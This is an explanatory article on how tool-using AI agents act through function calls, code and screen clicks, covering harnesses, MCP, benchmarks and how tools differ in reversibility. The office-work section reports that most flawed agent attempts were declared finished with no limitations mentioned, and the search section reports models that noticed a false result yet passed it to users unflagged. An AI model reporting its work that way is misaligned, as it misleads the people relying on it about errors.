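# AI agents that act through software tools, and how acting in software differs from acting with a body

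## What a tool-using agent is

A tool-using AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out some of the model's output as actions and returns the results to the model. By itself, a language model only produces text, continuing a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the surrounding software passes some of that text to a search engine, the model can draw on facts newer than its training. If the software passes it to a command line, the model can rename files, run programs or delete a database. Each of these outside programs is a *tool*, and the output that requests its use is a *tool call*.

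Lambert's lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* uses two requests to show why language models need tools. In the first, a user asks who the president is today. The model's knowledge ends with its training data, so its answer may be out of date, but a search would find the current one. In the second, a user tells the model to move every research paper in a downloads folder to another folder and add the date to each file name. More knowledge would not help with this request, because the model can't move or rename files just by writing text.

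Lambert treats a present-day language model as a system with three parts: the weights (the numbers a network learns in training), the tools, and the *harness*, the software that runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and keeps the record of the task. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two popular AI coding programs, are harnesses. The same weights can behave very differently in different harnesses, so an agent's test score reflects both the weights and the harness.

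A robot repeats the same cycle of acting and observing, but it uses motors instead of tool calls and cameras instead of returned text. How closely the two cycles match affects what agents can do and how they fail.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks how many times larger Brazil's population is than Portugal's, and the harness offers a search engine and a calculator. The harness starts by sending the model a single text, the *context*, which holds the question and a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the form its input must take. The model has no other connection to the tools. The task then runs like this:

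1. The model writes a search call, consisting of the tool's name and the query "population of Brazil", and stops generating.
2. The harness recognises the call, checks that the input has the right form, runs the search and adds the result to the context. Say the result gives 213 million.
3. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, which writes another search call, for Portugal. This result gives 10.7 million.
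4. With both numbers now in its context, the model writes a calculator call containing the expression 213 / 10.7. The harness runs it and adds the result, about 19.9.
5. The model writes "about 20 times" and no tool call. The harness treats the missing call as the end of the task and shows the user the answer.

So the model ran four times and the tools ran three times. The model never executes anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses. It writes a structured request, and other software handles the request, so the harness can refuse a call or ask a person first. In Strands Agents' *agent loop*, a documentation page for an agent-building toolkit, the calculator call consists of only an identifier, the name "calculator" and the expression to evaluate. The harness looks up the name in its register of tools before running anything.

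The model could have written both searches at once, since neither depends on the other, but the division had to wait for their results. It could also have skipped the calculator. Every call adds at least one extra round trip, and Anthropic advises against using tools where that delay outweighs the work. But a calculator computes the digits of an answer, whereas a model doing arithmetic unaided predicts likely ones. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for fifty digits of pi and writes a short program that computes them when run.

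Researchers describe this process with terms from the study of decision-making. An *action* is an output that is used outside the model, which here includes the two searches, the division and the final answer. An *observation* is what the agent receives after an action, such as the text of a search result. The *state* is the actual condition of the environment, which here includes the search engine's whole index and the pages behind it. The agent sees almost none of it. If the top result for Brazil quotes a census from 2010, the agent receives an outdated number, and nothing in the loop flags it. The *policy* is the rule that determines the next action from the history of observations and actions, and here it is the trained model. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from question to answer. A *reward* is a number that scores the attempt, for instance 1 if the answer is within one percent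 of the true ratio and 0 otherwise. Rewards are used in training and testing, not when an ordinary user asks a question.

### The loop as a decision process

The usual mathematical statement of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into AI with the example of a robot in an office building, where corridors look alike and the robot sometimes overshoots a turn. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, apply the same structure to an agent working in a company's files and records. Its parts are:

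- *S*, the set of possible states, with *s*ₜ for the state at step *t*. In the company's workspace a state takes in the contents of millions of files, the settings of every service and the system logs.
- *A*, the set of available actions, or *action space*, with *a*ₜ for the action at step *t*.
- *T*, the transition rule. For a given state and action it assigns a probability to each possible next state: *s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *T*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where "~" means "drawn at random from". A search normally leaves the workspace as it was, and an edit to a customer's record changes it.
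- *Ω*, the set of possible observations, and *O*, the rule that assigns each of them a probability after an action: *o*ₜ₊₁ ~ *O*(· | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ). After an edit the agent might receive the new record, a success message or an error.
- *R*, the reward for taking an action in a state.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means the agent has to choose without seeing the state. It has only its history, *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), and the policy π samples the next action given that history, *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *h*ₜ). In the population task, *o*₀ is the question with the tool descriptions, *a*₀ is the search for Brazil, *o*₁ is its result, *a*₁ is the search for Portugal, and *o*₂ is its result. An agent that used only *o*₂ would have Portugal's population, 10.7 million, but not the Brazilian figure it needs to divide by it.

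Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about corridors. An agent without memory does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Their remedy is a *belief state*, a probability for each state the agent might be in. In one example, the agent is in a row of four squares with a goal on the third. It starts on one of the other three, each equally likely, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. After it tries to move east and sees no goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 10%, 45% and 45%. After it tries to move east again and still sees no goal, the probability for the fourth square rises to 74%.

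Nobody can write out the full belief state for a workspace of millions of files, so builders of language-model agents use the context as a rough substitute. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) replaces the belief state with the task description plus as many recent observations, actions and rewards as fit in the context. In a long task, an early result can drop out of the context, and the agent then has to look it up again or do without it.

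Papers use these words differently. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of agents that do research, "state" means the prompt and the conversation so far, all of which the model can see. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the state includes both the databases and files and the record of the interaction. Here "state" always means the state of the environment. The study of AI scientists treats the tools as part of the environment. It splits the policy between the model and the harness, because the harness controls how the model is prompted, how its calls are routed and what is kept in memory. That division seems right, and it means that the same model with a different harness is a different agent.

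Another question is whether talking counts as acting. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the action space into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which fetch information or change something. This division works for a model's private reasoning, but less well for a message to a person who then acts on it. Kaelbling and colleagues don't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, arguing that in general every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way also loses time. Software comes closer than a physical environment to letting an agent gather information without changing anything, because reading a database record usually doesn't alter it.

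### Learning from reward, and learning to predict

*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model tries a task many times and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. On the population task, some rollouts would use a stale census figure, some would divide without the calculator and make a mistake, and some would reach the right ratio. Training makes the choices in the successful rollouts more likely. Formally, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the older way of training chat models on human preferences, where the model gives one response, receives one score and the episode ends. An agent takes many steps, and often the only score comes at the end. *ProgAgent*, for example, has a program check the final result and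 return 1 or 0. Lambert estimates that a single score may have to cover a rollout of a hundred thousand to a million tokens, which makes it hard to tell which choices led to the score. A lucky guess also gets the same score as a careful search that reaches the same result.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Classically, it predicts the next state. For software agents the state is usually too large to write down, so Li and colleagues define a world model as one that approximates the next observation without carrying out the action, and *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* also has it predict the reward. Ordinary agent training does not teach this skill. Lambert explains that trainers exclude the text that tools return from what the model learns to produce, so that it learns to write a search query but not to make up the search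 results. A world model learns to predict that excluded text. This would be pointless for a calculator, which is easy and harmless to run, but an accurate prediction could be very useful before running a command that deletes shared records.

### Prompted and trained tool use

A developer can give a model a new tool just by describing it in the context, as in the population task. The weights stay the same, and the model has to infer from a few lines of text when to call the tool and with what input. A developer can also train the model on the tool, which changes the weights. The model then learns to use the tool, including the format of the calls, from many examples of its use or from many scored attempts of its own.

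Anthropic offers both. For a few common jobs, such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a desktop, it publishes fixed tool formats and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful rollouts that use them. It tells developers that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents and recovers better from errors, but it gives no figures. Lambert cites some from Polar, a training system built at NVIDIA. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test made up of real bugs in open-source software, one model scored 3.8% in the Codex harness, which was unfamiliar to it, and 34.6% in Qwen Code, which it already used fluently. Reinforcement learning in Codex raised the first score to 26.4%, while the same training in Qwen Code raised the second only to 35.2%. Most of the original gap therefore came from inexperience with the harness rather than a lack of skill at fixing bugs.

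In current models, prompted and trained tool use differ only in degree. A model given an unfamiliar tool has normally been trained on tool calls in general, and the makers of open models have to prepare them for whatever tools a user may declare. "Prompted" now mostly means that the model has not been trained on that particular tool.

### From hand-written agents to agents that work for hours

Software agents are older than language models. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described a program that used Unix commands to act and to gather information, and planned with hand-written descriptions of what each command did. Other agents of the time handled one chore each, such as scheduling meetings or filtering e-mail. Language models began using tools between 2021 and 2023. WebGPT learned to browse the web to answer questions, ReAct interleaved reasoning and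 tool calls in one stream of text, and Toolformer learned to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine into the text it generated. These systems are now obsolete, although agents still follow ReAct's pattern. Today's coding agents read files, edit them and run tests many times within a single request. During the training of Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, one attempt at a task could involve thousands of tool calls.

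This growth is commonly measured by the *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These are mostly tasks whose results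 a program can check. The models did worse on work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

A horizon of a week means a week of the human's time, and the agent's own running time can be quite different. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night when Claude Code agents built eleven features for a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model was generating for only 26% of that time. During the rest, tools such as builds and test suites were running, or an agent was waiting for the next message.

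## The forms an action can take: function calls, code and clicks

The harness determines which of a language model's tokens count as an action. If a model writes `rm budget.xlsx`, a Unix command that deletes a file, in answer to a question about Unix, the user just reads it. If the model writes the same command inside a call to a command-line tool, the harness runs it and the file is deleted. Models learn in training to set their calls apart from ordinary text with special markers or a fixed layout, which the harness detects. Some harnesses use other rules, such as running every block of Python the model writes.

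Most agents act by calling ready-made functions, writing programs, or clicking and typing on a screen. One small task can illustrate all three. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows a spreadsheet called Supplies.xlsx with amounts of paper, ink and tape for May and June. The May column ends in a total, 184. The June column holds 130, 52 and 18, and the cell below them, C5, is empty. The agent has to fill in the June total, 200, and save the file.

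### Function calls

A function call names a tool and fills in its inputs. The developer describes each tool with a *schema*, a machine-readable list of the tool's inputs and their types. For example, a harness might offer two spreadsheet tools: `read_range`, which takes a file name and a block of cells, and `write_cell`, which takes a file name, a cell and the new content.

The model first calls `read_range` for cells A1 to C5, and the harness returns their contents as text. The model can now tell that the June figures are in C2 to C4 and that C5 is empty, so it writes a second call:

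```
{"tool": "write_cell", "file": "Supplies.xlsx",
 "cell": "C5", "content": "=SUM(C2:C4)"}
```

The harness checks the call against the schema, writes the formula, saves the file and returns a confirmation. The model then generates a reply telling the user that the total is in place. The task takes two tool calls and three runs of the model.

If the model misspells the tool's name or leaves out the cell, the check fails and the harness returns an error. The model can usually correct the call on the next try. Some systems prevent such mistakes by setting the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero while the model generates the call. But a schema only covers form, so a call with the wrong content can still pass. For example, `=SUM(B2:B4)` passes but puts May's total in June's column, and `=SUM(C2:C5)` passes but includes the cell in its own sum.

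The tools also limit what the agent can do. With only `read_range` and `write_cell`, it can't make the total bold or add a chart. This is a drawback for the user, but it gives the developer control. An agent with only `read_range` can answer questions about the file but can't damage it.

### Programs

An agent that acts through code may need only one tool, which runs whatever program the model writes. In the spreadsheet task the model might print the sheet with a first short program and then write a second:

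```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook
book = load_workbook("Supplies.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
sheet["C5"] = sum(sheet.cell(row, 3).value for row in range(2, 5))
book.save("Supplies.xlsx")
```

This takes two tool calls, the same as before. But for 300 such files, the function-calling agent needs 600 calls, and the contents of every file pass through its context. The program only needs a loop around the same five lines, and the numbers stay in its memory, where the model can't miscopy them.

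The program can go wrong in its own ways. If someone stored the 52 as text, Python stops with an error, and the model can fix the problem. If someone inserted a column, so that June is now in column D, the program runs without an error but writes the wrong sum in the wrong place. A loop would repeat this mistake 300 times before the model sees any result. The program also writes the number 200 instead of a formula, so the total won't update if someone corrects the figure for ink.

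In 2024, Xingyao Wang and colleagues argued for writing actions as code with CodeAct, an agent that acted only by writing Python. They tested 17 language models and found that, on tasks that needed several tools, success rates were up to 20 points higher when the models wrote code than when they wrote calls as structured text. Those models are obsolete, but the practice is now common, and coding agents do much of their work this way.

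### Clicks and keystrokes

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot and responds with screen coordinates and keystrokes. In Artificial Analysis' version of the task, the model clicks at (210, 237), which lies in cell C5, types 200, presses Enter and ends the task. It needs a screenshot before it starts, and a careful agent takes another before finishing to check that the number is in the right cell and the program has finished saving. With both screenshots, the task takes five calls: screenshot, click, type, screenshot, finish.

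A click is technically a function call too. The click tool takes two numbers that refer to a position in a picture, so a schema can check that they are numbers but not much else. Mouse actions can also be written as code. In OSWorld, a widely used test of computer-use agents from 2024, models move the mouse by writing lines of Python.

The model can misread the screen. If it takes the 52 for a 57, it types 205. Typing `=SUM(C2:C4)` would avoid this, because the spreadsheet program reads the cell values directly. The model can also miss its target. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, an early smartphone agent that could identify the right element and still fail because of a small error in position. In Supplies.xlsx, a click slightly too high lands on C4, and the total replaces the figure for tape. The program shows no error message, because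 a number is a valid entry in C4. Keystrokes can also go to the wrong place if the page is still loading or a dialog box has just opened.

Models have become much better at hitting small targets on a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding interface elements in screenshots of professional software, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%.

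Clicks work even in programs whose makers never planned for agents, but agents often use code instead when it would also work. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed all 361 tasks in a later version of OSWorld and found that about 15% needed only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30% or so, scripts could replace much of the clicking. In one such task, the agent must fill every blank cell in a block with the value above it, which is tedious by hand but takes only a few lines of Python. OSWorld grades only the final state of the machine, so a high score can reflect skill at coding as much as skill with a mouse. Epoch AI notes that models with a code tool scored considerably higher than those that only clicked.

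### What the size of an action space tells you

In the spreadsheet task, a function call and a click pose almost the same problem, although the click has far fewer options and so should be far easier to choose. A 20-token call from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can be any of 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings. There are only 2,073,600 possible targets for one click on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels.

Nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁰ strings are gibberish that the harness would reject. Once the model has chosen `write_cell` and the formula, it only has to choose which of the 104 cells shown in the example spreadsheet to write to. Many clicks also have the same effect. If a cell is 80 pixels wide and 20 high, clicking any of its 1,600 pixels selects it. Both agents are therefore choosing among about a hundred cells, once we exclude invalid actions and group those with the same effect. A trained model gives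 most of its probability to a handful of these cells.

The number of actions a task requires matters more than the number of possible actions the agent can choose from. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes would finish a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 300-step task only 5% of the time. A program that replaces 300 clicks with one action removes most of those chances to fail, even though there are far more possible programs than possible clicks.

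Feedback can matter even more. A combination lock with six wheels of ten digits has a million settings, and if it only opens or stays shut, someone without the code may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 60 tries are enough. A function call that returns "no such column" is like the clicking lock, because the error shows which part of the call was wrong. A misplaced mouse click that silently overwrites a number is worse than the lock without clicks, because the agent may believe the action succeeded.

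### Choosing among thousands of tools

Putting every tool's description in the context, as in the population task, works for a dozen tools but not for an agent connected to a whole company's software. At 200 tokens each, the descriptions of 5,000 tools would take up a million tokens before the task began, and many of them would be hard to tell apart.

The usual remedy is for the harness to keep the catalogue outside the context and give the model a tool for searching it. The model might search for "add up a spreadsheet column", and the harness would add the five closest descriptions to the context. According to Future Humanism (2026), a blog, tool search cut token use by 47% in GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. But the search can miss a tool whose description is vague or uses unexpected words, and the agent will then do without it or use a worse substitute.

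Agents connect to many of these tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Before MCP, developers often wrote a separate connection for every pairing of an agent with a service, so 10 agents and 100 services could need 1,000 connections. With MCP, each agent and each service needs to support the protocol only once, which reduces the total to 110 implementations.

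Under MCP, a program called a server offers the tools. When the harness connects, it requests a list of the tools with each one's name, description and input schema. The harness then forwards the model's calls to the server, which runs the tools. A tool on the user's own machine looks the same to the model as a remote one. Whoever runs the server also writes the descriptions, and the model has little other information about the tools.

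An MCP server can also offer control of a mouse as a tool. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that clicks, types and drags through an MCP server inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and runs shell commands on the same machine. An agent like this has to choose a form of action as well as a tool. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard*, built a test for that choice because earlier tests had looked mainly at skill with the screen. Their test gives agents both the screen and a set of MCP tools.

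### Tools that agents make for themselves

The action space can also grow while the agent is running. An MCP server can send a notice partway through a session that its list of tools has changed. An agent that can write code can add its own tools. After totalling columns in three spreadsheets, for example, it might save a function, `total_column(file, column)`, and call it in one line from then on. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, worked this way. It wrote small programs for jobs such as crafting a tool in the game, stored the ones that worked with a description of each, and looked them up when a similar job came along.

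A function like `total_column` makes success more likely by replacing a long sequence of steps with one, but it doesn't let the agent do anything new. Installing software or obtaining a password can let it do things it couldn't do before. Developers can't always foresee this from the list of tools they provide. Epoch AI saw models in OSWorld download Python libraries for editing spreadsheets even when their harness included no tool for running code. An agent that can click and type can open a terminal the same way it opens any other window on the desktop.

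### From two-minute tasks to office work

Acting through the screen was by far the weakest of the three forms in 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other organisations' tests. Models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software and reasoning, but their horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because they perceived the screen poorly. METR warned that the result for any single test was noisy. If the software horizon is 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon is 1 to 2.5 minutes. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, which gives a median human time of about 112 seconds for OSWorld's tasks and says the best systems then completed a little over 40% of them.

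Models can now do most of those short tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a corrected version of the test, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without a separate coding tool and the best system of any kind at 90.2%. People scored about 72% when the test first came out. Some of the rise in scores may come from repairs to the test, since its makers rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025 and have kept changing them. Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks to be broken, so 90% may be close to the highest score an agent can reach without cheating.

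In December 2026, Artificial Analysis tested agents on harder office work, with 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and couldn't access the documents' text or files directly. They had 17 tools: 15 for the browser, one that ran several browser actions in a single call, and one that ended the task. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and all had a two-hour limit. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

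GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the points they lost came from two tasks that involved following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and the three GPT models scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to distinguish the best models by how well they use a browser.

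The firm then ran the same tasks without a browser, giving the models the files directly and tools to run code, view an image and finish the task. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. Opus 5.5 had already scored 100% on the other 50 tasks, so its gain must have come from the two tasks with drawn lines. On a separate set of 25 longer banking tasks, Terra's costs were about 80% lower with code. So when an agent could be given the file, clicking is an expensive way to work, even where it's reliable.

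Clicking caused almost none of the lost points. Five models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the lost points in each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. Retrying had limited benefit, because 29% to 54% of the lost points for four of the models were on items they got wrong every time.

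The agents also rarely noticed or admitted their mistakes. Of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, 349 (87%) ended with the agent reporting that the work was done and mentioning no limitations. For someone who relies on such an agent, this may matter more than the 98%, because the few errors are mostly wrong values in a file that looks finished, and the agent's report doesn't show where to look.

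### Work that takes people hours

The office tasks come with a clear brief and the necessary files, but much real work doesn't, and agents do worse on it. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which made the original OSWorld, published a harder successor in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first version. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task.

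In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, use an old-fashioned reimbursement website, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through e-mail and bank records, and recover a missing employee detail from an earlier report. While it works, a new e-mail arrives that changes the claim. Two records also conflict, and the agent has to ask the user because only the user can resolve the conflict. The user is a program that answers from a fixed set of facts.

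The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, though it scored 83.5% on the corrected version of the first OSWorld. A task in the new test counts as complete only if the final state passes every checkpoint, and there are about 27 per task. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would have completed about one task in eleven million. So its missed checkpoints must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

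*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents handled individual clicks and commands well, and attributes their failures to losing track of the task. The agents forgot constraints in the instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their steps and tokens on finding and repairing their own errors. These problems would also affect an agent that worked through function calls or code.

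The interface still made some difference. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page kept by project partner Snorkel AI, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks when it sent actions one at a time and 20.6% when it could send several in one call. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 13.9% and 18.2%.

Scores have risen quickly since June. In early December 2026, the highest strict score on Snorkel AI's page was 44.3%, by Claude Opus 5, or 77.7% with partial credit. The page also lists the same model with the same settings at 31.4%, without explanation, so the higher figure needs some caution. For the newest models, developers report partial-credit scores on a subset of tasks that need no internet connection. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for that model, released in November, on a revised version called OSWorld 2.1. This score isn't comparable with the 20.6%, because the scoring and the tasks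 both differ. The change of version alone may matter a good deal, since OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, and Anthropic lists the same model at 79.5% on 2.1.

These results allow a rough update of METR's comparison. A model that completes 44% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours probably has a time horizon of an hour or so on this kind of work, compared with about two minutes in 2025. Over the same period, the horizon for software tasks rose from under two hours to about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the software horizon is still about 25 to 40 times longer. The true gap may be smaller, since the software figure includes newer models than Opus 5, and the two sets of tasks weren't designed to be compared. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still predicts that horizons will differ by several orders of magnitude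 across economically valuable work.

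## What calculators, search engines, databases and simulators each do

Tools differ in their effect on the world outside the model. A calculator computes a result and changes nothing. A search engine normally changes nothing either, but it gives the agent new information. A database lets the agent read stored facts or change them, and the changes remain after the agent has finished. A simulator imitates another system, such as a chemical process or a braking car, so the agent can find out what an action would do without taking it.

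These differences matter most when a call goes wrong. If a calculator doesn't respond, the agent can send the request again, but resending a request to a billing service may charge the customer twice.

### Reading, changing, repeating and undoing

| Term | Definition | Example | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing action | Returns information about the state and leaves the state as it was | Reading a customer's record | Opening an unread e-mail, which marks it as read |
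| Effecting action | Changes the state in at least some circumstances | Saving a new address in the record | Working out a customer's new balance without saving it |
| Repeatable (idempotent) action | Doing it twice in a row leaves the same state as doing it once | Setting a ticket's status to "closed" | Deleting the oldest ticket, since a second call deletes another one |
| Transaction | A group of changes that either all take effect or all fail to | Moving $50 between two accounts in one database | Inserting 100 rows with a command that can stop halfway |
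| Reversible action | Some other available action restores the earlier state | Renaming a file | Charging a card, since a refund doesn't erase the charge |

In the notation of the decision process, an action *a* is a sensing action if it leaves every state *s* unchanged, so that *T*(*s* | *s*, *a*) = 1, and returns an observation that depends on *s*. A calculator call meets only the first condition, because 213 / 10.7 has the same answer whatever the state of the world. It is therefore computation, neither a sensing nor an effecting action. The same is true of a call to a self-contained simulator, although people read a simulator's output as a prediction about some other system.

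An action is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. In symbols, *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*), where *f*(*s*) is the state that results from taking the action in state *s*. An idempotent action can still do damage. An example from Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for building MCP servers, is a tool that deletes a user account. The first deletion is destructive, even though a second has no further effect.

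Reversing an action differs from *compensating* for it, which means taking a later action to repair some of the damage. For example, deleting a record can't retract a message that someone has already received (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*). *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the word "transaction" to an agent's whole task, which must either meet its conditions or have its intermediate effects rolled back or compensated for. This is a weaker guarantee than a database gives. Rolling back the database doesn't restore the caches, files and outside services that the agent also touched (Zhang, 2026, *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*).

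Some of these distinctions are already part of MCP, the protocol that connects agents to many of their tools. A tool's developer can label it as read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world", meaning it deals with things outside a closed system. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a tool without labels counts as open-world, unsafe to repeat and able to make changes, possibly destructive ones. A harness might run a read-only tool automatically and ask the user before running a destructive one. But the labels are only hints, and a server can falsely apply the read-only label to a tool that deletes files.

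### Calculators

An agent with a calculator first has to decide whether to use it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave 4,000 arithmetic problems to four small models. They counted the calculator as necessary if a model got a problem wrong at least once in ten tries without it. The models' decisions failed to match this need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems. Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly unnecessary calls (38.2% of all problems), while Llama-3.2-3B's were mostly failures to make necessary ones (39.0%). Failing to make a necessary call is usually worse, since an unnecessary one only wastes a little time.

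Larger models also sometimes fail to use tools when they would help. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 skipped many useful calls on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers.

The agent must then write the right expression. A missing bracket produces an error message, but a misplaced decimal point can produce a wrong answer without any warning. In the population task, if the agent types 1.07 instead of 10.7, the calculator correctly returns about 199 for 213 / 1.07. A rough estimate would catch this mistake, because 200 divided by 10 is 20. *Tools Fail* (2024), which gave models the output of a deliberately broken calculator, describes people making the same kind of check, such as expecting 120 times 131 to be around 10,000 and end in zero.

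Models often skip this check. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models solve 300 arithmetic problems by running code, and secretly changed the numbers the code returned. In the milder version, they multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems. The models gave the wrong number as their answer 35.5% of the time on average (range 4.9% to 60.4%), and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without a tool. Even when the factor was between about 2 and 101, the models accepted the result 24.5% of the time.

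Real calculators don't behave like this, so trusting them is usually right. But a model's own faulty program can also return a wrong number without an error message, and a model in the habit of trusting tools would accept it. Models also make the opposite mistake. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 attempts at mathematics problems and found a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers. In over half of these conflicts, the model kept its own result. Telling models to trust tools more, or less, would reduce one of these mistakes and increase the other.

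### Search engines

A search can bring in facts that the model never learned. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones. If someone asks for the date of an event that never happened, a search will still return pages about similar events.

The agent also has to choose the query and judge the results. A failed search might return an error or an empty list, but a false result usually looks the same as a true one. Yang and colleagues tested this with 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a set that includes questions about facts that change over time. The tested models searched the live web, and another model rewrote the results to contain a false answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the false answer could be the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.

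The 14 models repeated plausible false answers like this one 68.0% of the time. They repeated made-up names or implausible numbers 36.9% of the time. When the search results gave an answer that belonged to a completely different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

Plausible false search results changed the models' answers 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. Accepting a search result over the model's memory is often sensible, because the memory may be out of date, and the models accepted false answers more often for facts that change quickly.

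Most of these models were small or inexpensive. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave the false answer to 33.3% to 40.0% of the questions they had answered correctly unaided. Telling models to verify tool results reduced the problem. Without that instruction, some models questioned a result and even stated the correct answer in their reasoning, then gave the user the false one without a warning.

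### Reading a database

A database has a definite structure, so an agent can ask it much more precise questions than a search engine. A query that names a missing column fails with an error, but a valid query runs normally even if it asks for the wrong thing. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that selects patients by the date of their visit when the study needs the date of their diagnosis. An agent may also leave out a filter and count trial accounts as customers.

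The agent can also misread a correct result. In Zhang's main example, a user asks how many accounts one account was connected to during March. The database finds 343 but returns only the first 100 rows, along with the total. An agent that counts the rows will report 100. If it finds that 12 of those rows meet a further condition, the true number could be anything from 12 to 255, because any of the other 243 rows might meet it too. Zhang proposes that the database attach a record of what is missing to every result, so that a program can check the agent's statement against it.

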